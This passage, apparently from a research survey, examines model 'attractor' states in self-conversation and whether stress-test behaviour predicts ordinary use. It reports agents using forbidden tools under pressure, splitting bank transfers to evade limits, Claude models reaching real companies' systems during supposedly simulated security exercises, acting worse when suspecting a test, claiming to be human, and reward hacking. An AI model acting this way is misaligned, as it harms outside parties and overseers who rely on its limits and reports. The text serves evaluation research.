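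Models also differ in how they respond to a nearly empty message sent repeatedly. When a user sent only "hi" again and again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it would stop responding and then wrote "[No response]". Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number in the count, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos Preview wrote long serial stories, including one in which 11 animals from "Hi-topia" face a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Anthropic studied this at scale only for Mythos Preview, so the evidence for the older models is anecdotal. Mythos Preview's conversations all differed in content but followed much the same course, with about seven turns of confusion, then a story or game that escalated for 50 to 100 turns, then very short replies.

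### Comparisons across developers

A February 2026 comparison ran models from several developers in a similar harness, with five opening messages and 30 turns. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and write procedures, Grok 4.1 Fast produced streams of invented jargon, and Claude models wrote about stillness and about letting the conversation rest. OLMo models had no clear attractor, though some of their conversations ended in a long series of goodbyes.

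GPT-5.2's habit of returning to technical procedures was surprisingly hard to suppress. When the researchers told it to talk about climbing, it drifted back to them. They then wrote a system prompt that prohibited its habits. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the model was writing a branching decision system. When they combined the prohibition with the climbing topic, it stayed on climbing but analysed it like an engineer tracing a chain of failures. Three runs of this last test gave similar results. The sample is small, but a tendency that returns despite a direct instruction is better evidence of a disposition than one that appears only when the model has no other task.

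The OLMo results also offer a rough test of the ordering from repetition to invention, because they cover several stages of training. Copies from early in fine-tuning got stuck on short repeated strings or bullet points. Later ones exchanged whole paragraphs word for word. After preference training, the copies wrote tutorials and advancing stories, and late in reinforcement learning they wrote mostly calm, meditative farewells. Fallbacks became more complex with training at first, much as Ivgi and colleagues found, but became less varied again in the final stage. The results also cast doubt on the idea that attractors are simply base-model behaviour that survives post-training, since we would then expect further post-training to weaken them instead of producing new ones.

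*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with a copy of themselves or another model. They converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic so that only differences in approach remained. Conversations between copies of the same model started close together, then moved towards regions that differed between models.

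To measure how separate these regions were, they calculated a score for each model A:

S(A) = min_{B≠A} d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final messages and those of another model B. Every model scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence of separate regions. But d²(A, B) always equals W(A) + W(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 1.84, so the score alone is not enough to show that their regions are separate.

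Other parts of the study are more convincing. When both copies of a model had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against, the region they drifted to still differed between models. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

The behaviour behind these regions is the best evidence that fallbacks are specific to each model. Another model scored each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Anthropic had independently found that Haiku 4.5 made the conversation its topic more often than other Claude models did. The two groups used different openings, harnesses and scoring methods, so neither set-up probably created the tendency.

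Haiku also kept this habit when its partner was a different model. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's final message moved from where it ended with a copy of itself towards where its partner ended with a copy of *itself*:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints each model reaches when talking to a copy of itself, and m is model A's endpoint when talking to model B. An α of 0 means that A has not moved towards its partner, and an α of 1 means that it has moved the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so an evaluator who saw GPT-4.1 nano only in conversations with other models might attribute its partners' habits to it. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

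### Fallbacks that many models share

Some attractors are much less specific to one model. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models all claimed to have subjective experience when prompted to attend to their own processing. Their descriptions of the state were more alike across model families than their descriptions in any of the control conditions. Such a claim from Claude is therefore weak evidence that Claude differs from other models.

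The bliss state may not be peculiar to Claude either. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message self-conversations with six models, and several reached the state. Only one of the six was a Claude model, so the state must also occur in models from other developers. However, Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe it as profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual expression, while Anthropic's later card describes long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. A calmer spiritual conversation might fit only the first description. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of transcripts, we cannot tell how widespread the state is, or whether later Claude models lost the tendency entirely or only its most flamboyant form.

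Repetition is the most widely shared ending. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of different models began copying each other's last message within 25 turns in 35 of 50 conversations. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that combining different models does not prevent long conversations from narrowing, although how far they narrow depends on the model family. Two people who did nothing but talk to each other for a month might also run out of things to say, so it is unsurprising that these conversations narrow. The useful evidence is what they narrow to.

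### How much the harness decides

One objection is that the attractors come from how researchers set up the conversations. An unusual opening like "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" sounds like an invitation to a certain kind of conversation, and a model that replies in a dreamy style may only be matching it. The harness also puts one assistant's words in the user's turn, which is rare in post-training.

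The strongest support for the objection comes from Anthropic itself. When the two copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically stopped before the spiritual exchanges, emoji and silence of the bliss state. The copies that did reach it seem to have done so partly because the harness made them continue a conversation they would otherwise have ended.

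The role each model is given also matters. In the February comparison, the researchers asked one copy of Grok to play a human user, and the conversation turned to fantasy football, video games and recipes. Someone who tried the February set-up on GPT-4o mostly got lists about engaging stakeholders, but GPT-4o wrote mystical messages when its partner already had a mystical persona.

There is also evidence against the objection. Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety audits, where it had a specific task or role instead of an invitation to talk freely. In one audit, it began by planning an illegal network and ended with short lines about a "gateless gate". The lower rate suggests that open-ended openings make the state much more likely, but they can't be its only cause. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes conversations that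 opened with only "Hello there" and still settled into a few patterns that were hard to break. Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed from one another in these conversations.

The objection also does not explain why models differ under the same harness. If the same five openings make GPT-5.2 write procedures and Grok write jargon, the openings alone cannot account for the difference. The harness may determine whether a tendency appears and how extreme it becomes, while the model determines which tendency it is. Broken tools likewise affected behaviour in combination with the model's own tendencies.

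### When the context is wrong

The experiments so far mostly give models too little context. A corrupted context still has content, and the fallback tends to follow that content. The lists about Haru Tanemura are a mild example, since the heading falsely implies that the artist exists, and the models continued as if that were true.

*Mapping LLM attractor states* gave DeepSeek V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection, all between a user and another model, and asked which part felt "most alive right now". DeepSeek's answers largely reflected what it had just read. They fell into five clusters, and a classifier using only the original conversation could predict the cluster moderately well, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One cluster consisted of sensual language, which the project traced to the roughly 20% of conversations that bordered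 on pornography.

The clusters also showed some sign of being specific to the model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no sensual cluster under the same procedure. But one reader objected that the question, which asks for a feeling in emotional language, might have created the clusters. The reader suggested asking for any word or image that came to mind, to see whether the same clusters appeared. This would be a simple test of stability, which a classifier that predicts answers to only one question cannot provide.

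A case from the February comparison shows how such a test can fail. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had talked until they had little left to say. One then began its message with a marker that normally introduces the user's turn, said the conversation was over, and claimed to have been a human all along. The transcript now contained false information about who was speaking. A researcher continued from it and asked, "so you were a human all along?" The model said yes. When asked to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude.

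Claude's claim to be human most likely came from the misplaced marker, which made a human's message the natural continuation. On the persona view, the model had briefly switched to writing the human's side of the conversation. Read alone, the claim looks like a serious lie, because Anthropic trains its models not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. But it occurred only once and changed with the wording of the question, so it would be a mistake to infer that Claude tends to claim to be human. It is good evidence, though, that a damaged transcript can make Claude do so.

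Some damaged conversation histories bring out stable differences between models. In the distress study, researchers damaged the history by rejecting every answer, including correct answers to ordinary questions. On the impossible puzzles, high distress was over 70 times as common in Gemma 3 27B as in models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. That likelihood ratio is far higher than the one a religious text gives for DeepSeek over Qwen. The distress also appeared with different kinds of question.

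Scrambled text has so far revealed less about individual models. The small model given shuffled Wikipedia passages fell back on common words, and this fallback should look similar in any model trained on English. If larger models treat scrambled text as a puzzle, a code or a corrupted file, their guesses might be more distinctive.

### A replication that would settle it

Of the fallbacks described here, Haiku's comments on the conversation and Gemma's distress have the strongest evidence of being stable and specific to the model. The evidence for GPT-5.2's return to engineering is promising but comes from only a few runs. The subjects that models choose when given near-empty prompts are stable within a style of prompt and specific to a model family, but they barely distinguish models within that family. Repetition and invented facts are too common to identify a model. The bliss state was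 reliable in Claude Opus 4 under one harness, but how specific it is to that model depends on how researchers define the state.

All of these judgements are limited because each model comes from a single training run. Ko and Geiping repeat a debate with three seeds, but this changes only the random choices made while the model writes, not its weights. It therefore can't show whether Haiku's habit comes from Anthropic's training recipe or from chance in the run that produced Haiku. The changes between Claude versions don't settle this either, because the developers changed both the recipe and the run.

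A better study would train several models on each of a few recipes, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. It would be expensive for a frontier model, but researchers could do it with small open models, or repeat only the post-training. They would then measure how often each model shows a given fallback across many prompts and several harnesses, and split the variation into parts:

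V_total = V_recipe + V_run + V_context + V_interaction + V_sampling

V_recipe is the variation between recipes, and V_run is the variation between runs of the same recipe. V_context is the variation due to prompts and harnesses that affect all models alike, while V_interaction is the variation due to models responding differently to the same change of context. V_sampling is the variation between repeats of the same test on the same model. If V_context is most of the total, the fallback mainly reflects the test. If V_interaction is large, the tendency may be real, but an evaluator has to name the context in which it appears.

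Suppose five models are trained with one recipe and five with another. Consciousness is the main topic in 68–72% of conversations with the first five models and 3–6% with the second five. The tendency would then come from the recipe, and a developer could expect it in the next model trained the same way. If the rates for the first five were instead 5%, 12%, 40%, 66% and 70%, the tendency would still be real in each model, but an evaluator would have to test every new one.

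The researchers should include some prompts and harnesses that they did not use to identify the fallback. Before running these, they should write down their prediction and a definition of the fallback that does not depend on one model's style. For the bliss state, they would score spiritual content separately from emoji and capital letters, and let the models end the conversation in half of the runs. For corrupted context, they should give every model the same damaged transcripts, scrambled pages and false documents, along with intact versions of each. The intact versions are needed because a model that writes about religion or engineering whenever it has the chance is not displaying a fallback.

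## Does behaviour under stress predict behaviour elsewhere? Agents under pressure and in misconfigured environments

Suppose the shop's agent reports honest totals on most days but makes up a figure when a tool fails an hour before a deadline. The owner may need to replace the agent, or he may only need to stop sending it urgent requests while the database is down. The right choice depends on whether the agent's behaviour under stress predicts its behaviour the rest of the time, which is the third point on which the four views disagree.

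If stress exposes a tendency that training hid, models that do badly under stress should also do somewhat worse in ordinary use. If the situation itself produces the behaviour, a stress test predicts behaviour only in similar situations. On the persona view, how well a stress test predicts ordinary behaviour depends on whether the stressful scenario makes the model play a different character from its usual one.

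### A safe tool that never works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break an explicit rule when obeying it prevents them from finishing a task. They used language models to generate 979 workplace scenarios about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error stating that the fault lies in the system, not in the agent's request. The agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool, but it may also give up.

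In each run, the researchers applied one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to restrict or replace the agent, offers of influence, or weaker oversight. (They call the last kind "evaluation awareness", but its messages are about how likely anyone is to catch a violation, not whether the situation is a test.) The agent first received the task alone and had up to 12 turns. It then received 12 increasingly intense messages from increasingly senior people, with up to 12 more turns after each. The run counted as unsafe if the agent used the forbidden tool at any point. In the neutral comparison, the agent received only the task and had up to 12 turns.

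The table gives the share of unsafe runs. For the last column, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its effects.

| Model | Task only | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
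| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The models knew the rule. When the researchers asked whether using the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average.

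Pressure is not the only difference between the first two columns, however. A run under pressure lasts up to 156 turns, so the agent has 13 rounds in which to break the rule instead of one. If it broke the rule with the same probability q in every round, and the rounds were independent, the probability of at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − q)¹³

For GPT-4o, q is 4.7%, and the formula gives 46.5%, close to the measured rate of 46.1% under pressure. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule more often than the formula predicts (77.8% against 39%). The formula probably overstates the effect of extra time, because a model that has refused several times is likely to refuse again. But without runs of the same length that contain 12 neutral reminders, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from pressure.

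Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence that the messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message. If extra time alone had caused the violations, they should have been spread across the round. But GPT-4o also gave up in about half of all rounds, and giving up triggered the next message, so a plain request to try again might have had a similar effect.

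The results show that a neutral test can miss large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored nearly the same when they had only the task, but under pressure Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule in 12% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 78%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between neutral and pressured scores is about 0.68. Part of that correlation comes from the test's design, because every run under pressure begins with a neutral round. Both scores also come from the same scenarios with the same forbidden tools, so the correlation doesn't establish that either score predicts conduct outside the benchmark.

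### Rules that are harder to keep

A change in the task itself complicates the next comparison. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied what happens when an agent cannot reach its goal within the rules. They adapted three sets of agent tasks, including travel planning, and added a medical scenario. They measured how well an agent kept the rules with a safety adherence rate:

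SAR = (1/T) Σₜ (1/Kₜ) Σₖ cₜₖ

T is the number of steps in a run, Kₜ is the number of rules that apply at step t, and cₜₖ is 1 if the agent keeps rule k at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the share of applicable rules the agent keeps at each step, averaged over the run.

Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rate of adherence to the rules fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while the share of runs in which it reached its goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success rate also fell.

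The high-pressure condition added strict rules and tasks that conflict with them. In one example, the agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane, but the fastest train arrives five hours too late. In some tasks, refusing was the only acceptable response. An agent might follow fewer rules in this condition because they were harder to follow, even if urgency had no effect on it.

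An experiment meant to reduce the problem helps separate the effect of urgency from that of harder tasks. The researchers kept the agent's planning component from seeing urgent messages and failed attempts. Gemini's adherence under high pressure then rose from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's rose only from 0.545 to 0.561. About seven-eighths of GPT-4o's original drop remained, which suggests that most of it came from the harder tasks. Urgency seems to have mattered more for Gemini. In one travel case, the researchers also removed the urgency but left the conflict in place, and the agent refused instead of booking a flight.

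The two models with the largest drops still kept the most rules under high pressure. Only Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B swapped places in the ranking of the five models between low and high pressure. Low-pressure behaviour was therefore a fairly good guide to which models would do better under high pressure, but a poor guide to how often they would break the rules.

### Giving a chatbot something to do

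Some safety tests give the model no way to act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one example, a model asked to transfer $2,000 refused when it didn't have the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it did.

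The table gives the share of runs in which a model with the tool made or attempted a prohibited transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The corresponding rate for the chatbots was zero only because they had no tool for making transfers. Their advice is a fairer comparison. Llama never recommended breaking the rules, so its behaviour did differ between the two settings, and a test of its advice would have been a poor predictor of its actions. Mistral's advice broke the rules in 18% of emergencies, the same rate as when it could act, and in 18% of the requests that needed arithmetic.

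Yu and colleagues also compared a bank that blocked prohibited transfers with one that allowed them. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs with the first bank and completed them in 41% with the second. Yu and colleagues infer that safeguards can hide an agent's attempts to break rules. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two rates differ, because the second bank should not have stopped any prohibited transfers. The two versions probably differed in some other way.

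The emergencies most resemble ordinary pressure among these requests, and Llama had its lowest rate of violations on them, possibly because urgent appeals for money resemble the scams and safety tests that post-training teaches models to resist. If so, adding pressure to a scenario can make a model more careful by making the danger easier to recognise.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

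In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during stress tests meant to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. In each, the model was attempting a security exercise with a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so these are cases of degraded input caused by a broken environment.

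Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have inferred so much about the models' beliefs from their writing. It now attributed their behaviour to *biased reasoning*, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

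The case that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of information the model had received from its tools to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. After 72%, it had described the evidence as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not address whether it was real.

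This comparison doesn't prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies had not been told there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement should need stronger evidence before concluding that a website is real. But the evidence accumulated over more than 1,800 actions, and the model never systematically tested whether the statement was true.

The replays are more persuasive. Researchers returned to a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan and changed the evidence in front of it. With signs of a real system, the model's output mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation, because the model's statements about its surroundings changed much more than its actions did.

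When told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model stopped its original plan every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. It stopped in 90% of replays when reminded of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, and in 40% when reminded three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

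Other models crossed the same boundary for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Given stronger evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. An evaluator who recorded only the intrusions would have missed that one model needed to be told clearly that the systems were real, while Opus 4.7 needed to be told clearly that it had no permission.

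Having an acceptable way to stop also affected what agents did, as it did for agents that fabricated after tool failures. An unreleased research model had continued after its assigned target shut down. When researchers replayed that moment with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty, it stopped within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to end its exercise during the incident itself, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

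### Whether earlier tests gave a warning

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misconduct this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when something legitimate blocked its way. Anthropic released the other because employees found it more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. None of the tests had combined a security exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

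After the incidents, researchers built simulated versions of them. Mythos 5, which had caused the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next highest, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is some evidence that stress tests can identify the model that behaves worst elsewhere, but the researchers already knew which model that was and designed the scenarios to reproduce its behaviour. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four separate runs, took a severely harmful action in only 22% of its simulated runs.

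Mythos 5 has also misbehaved without this configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that it took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running. The incidents show that conduct in a test can carry over to real systems when the situation still looks like a test. They are much weaker evidence of how the model behaves when given an ordinary task, such as adding up refunds.

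### Acting for a test or a story

The main objection to stress tests is that models may recognise them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that handwritten and adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

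A model could also recognise a scenario as a familiar kind of story without recognising it as a test. At the highest intensities in *PropensityBench*, messages describe a company that has lost over 95% of its revenue, or a deadline less than an hour away, and the agent has one forbidden tool that would solve the problem. In fiction, a machine in this position usually uses the forbidden tool. Human reviewers checked the scenarios for realism, but a scenario can seem plausible to a person and still resemble many stories in the training data.

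*Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence in research that describes AI failures in human terms. It objects that researchers usually choose a behaviour such as deception and then build scenarios to capture it, so the scenario design determines what counts as an example. *Lessons from a Chimp* adds that many studies of scheming have no control condition, or one that does not rule out a simpler explanation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that such experiments often bear little resemblance to real use, but replies that they still point to behaviours that could become dangerous as more capable models spread. It also proposes looking for real incidents in publicly available information.

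A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 40% of the runs it classifies as simulations and 2% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 80% of test runs as simulations, it will act harmfully in about 32% of test runs. If it misclassifies only 1% of real tasks as simulations, it will act harmfully in about 2.4% of real tasks, so the test will overstate the danger more than tenfold. If a model instead behaves better in runs it classifies as simulations, the test will understate the danger.

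Anthropic's simulated incidents seem to be of the first kind. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of its runs with such an action, Mythos 5 had said the whole environment was fake. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. The models were correct that something was fake, because the incidents were simulated.

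Anthropic replies that a model which considers harm acceptable in a simulation is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in one. The best support for this reply comes from the original incidents, in which Mythos 5 and the unreleased research model both treated the real internet as a simulation. Training may encourage this mistake, because many training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings weren't real.

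An unexplained error or a missing file could make a model suspect that it is being tested, even during real work. An evaluator who removes every sign of artificiality might therefore create a scenario that is less suspicious than a real fault, and so misjudge how models behave when real faults occur.

Building tests from real conversations makes them harder for models to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models in real use did, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

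### Comparing test results with ordinary use

The decisive study would measure many models under stress before release and then measure how the same models behave in ordinary use. It should also include a neutral test, because the question is whether stress adds anything to what a neutral test would predict. For model j, researchers could fit

log uⱼ = α + βnⱼ + γsⱼ + εⱼ

Here uⱼ is the rate of misconduct in use, nⱼ is the neutral score, sⱼ is the stress score, α is a constant and εⱼ is the remaining error. If γ is clearly above zero, two models with the same neutral score but different stress scores tend to behave differently in use. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have been a good pair to compare.

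A study correlating stress scores with conduct in use would need more models than most benchmarks include. If 12 models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.83. With 50 models, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. These intervals assume that the models are independent, which versions from one developer are not. Researchers would also have to keep the supporting software fixed. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same supporting software raised one model to the top of a scale and left another unchanged.

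*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) leaves the comparison of benchmark scores with real outcomes, such as incident reports and user complaints, to future work. Of the 37 behaviours it measured, all except self-preservation loaded in the same direction on the single factor that best summarised the differences between models. This suggests that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly on the benchmark, which may or may not extend beyond it.

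Williams and colleagues have come closest to the decisive study. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They compared the replayed conversations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are the study's closest equivalent to a stress test, but they cover only prohibited content.

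When the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts, which is barely better than chance. This may be partly because of how the Challenging Prompts were selected. Prompts on which one model failed are a biased sample of the situations in which the next will fail, just as recordings on which Whisper had failed were a poor basis for comparing it with other speech recognisers.

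The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misconduct, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some types of misconduct are much more common than others, so a forecast could achieve a high correlation just by separating the common types from the rare ones. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The replays beat this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially.

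The largest error involved tools. The forecast for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking* (earning a high score in training by a route the developers did not intend), was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The behaviour of the agents most exposed to broken tools is therefore the hardest to forecast in this way. The main study also left out OpenAI's coding product and business customers.

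A stress test can still be useful if it predicts ordinary conduct poorly. The overall rate of misconduct in use is

u = Σ_c P(c) × r(c)

Here P(c) is how often condition c occurs, and r(c) is how often the model misbehaves when it does. Suppose a task becomes impossible in one session out of 10,000, and the model then acts harmfully 30% of the time. A sample of 10,000 ordinary sessions would contain 0.3 harmful acts on average, so an evaluator would probably see none, but 100 million sessions would contain about 3,000. A stress test can measure r(c) for rare conditions but not P(c), and Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulated incidents arise in use.

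Developers could estimate both from real faults. They could collect past sessions in which a tool failed, replay them with a new model before release, and compare its behaviour with what it does after release when the same kind of tool fails. They could also compare its behaviour in the replays with what it does in sessions without faults. If models that invent figures in the replays also misstate figures more often when every tool works, the shop's owner should replace his agent. If they misstate figures only when tools fail, he could keep it and have the database report missing rows.
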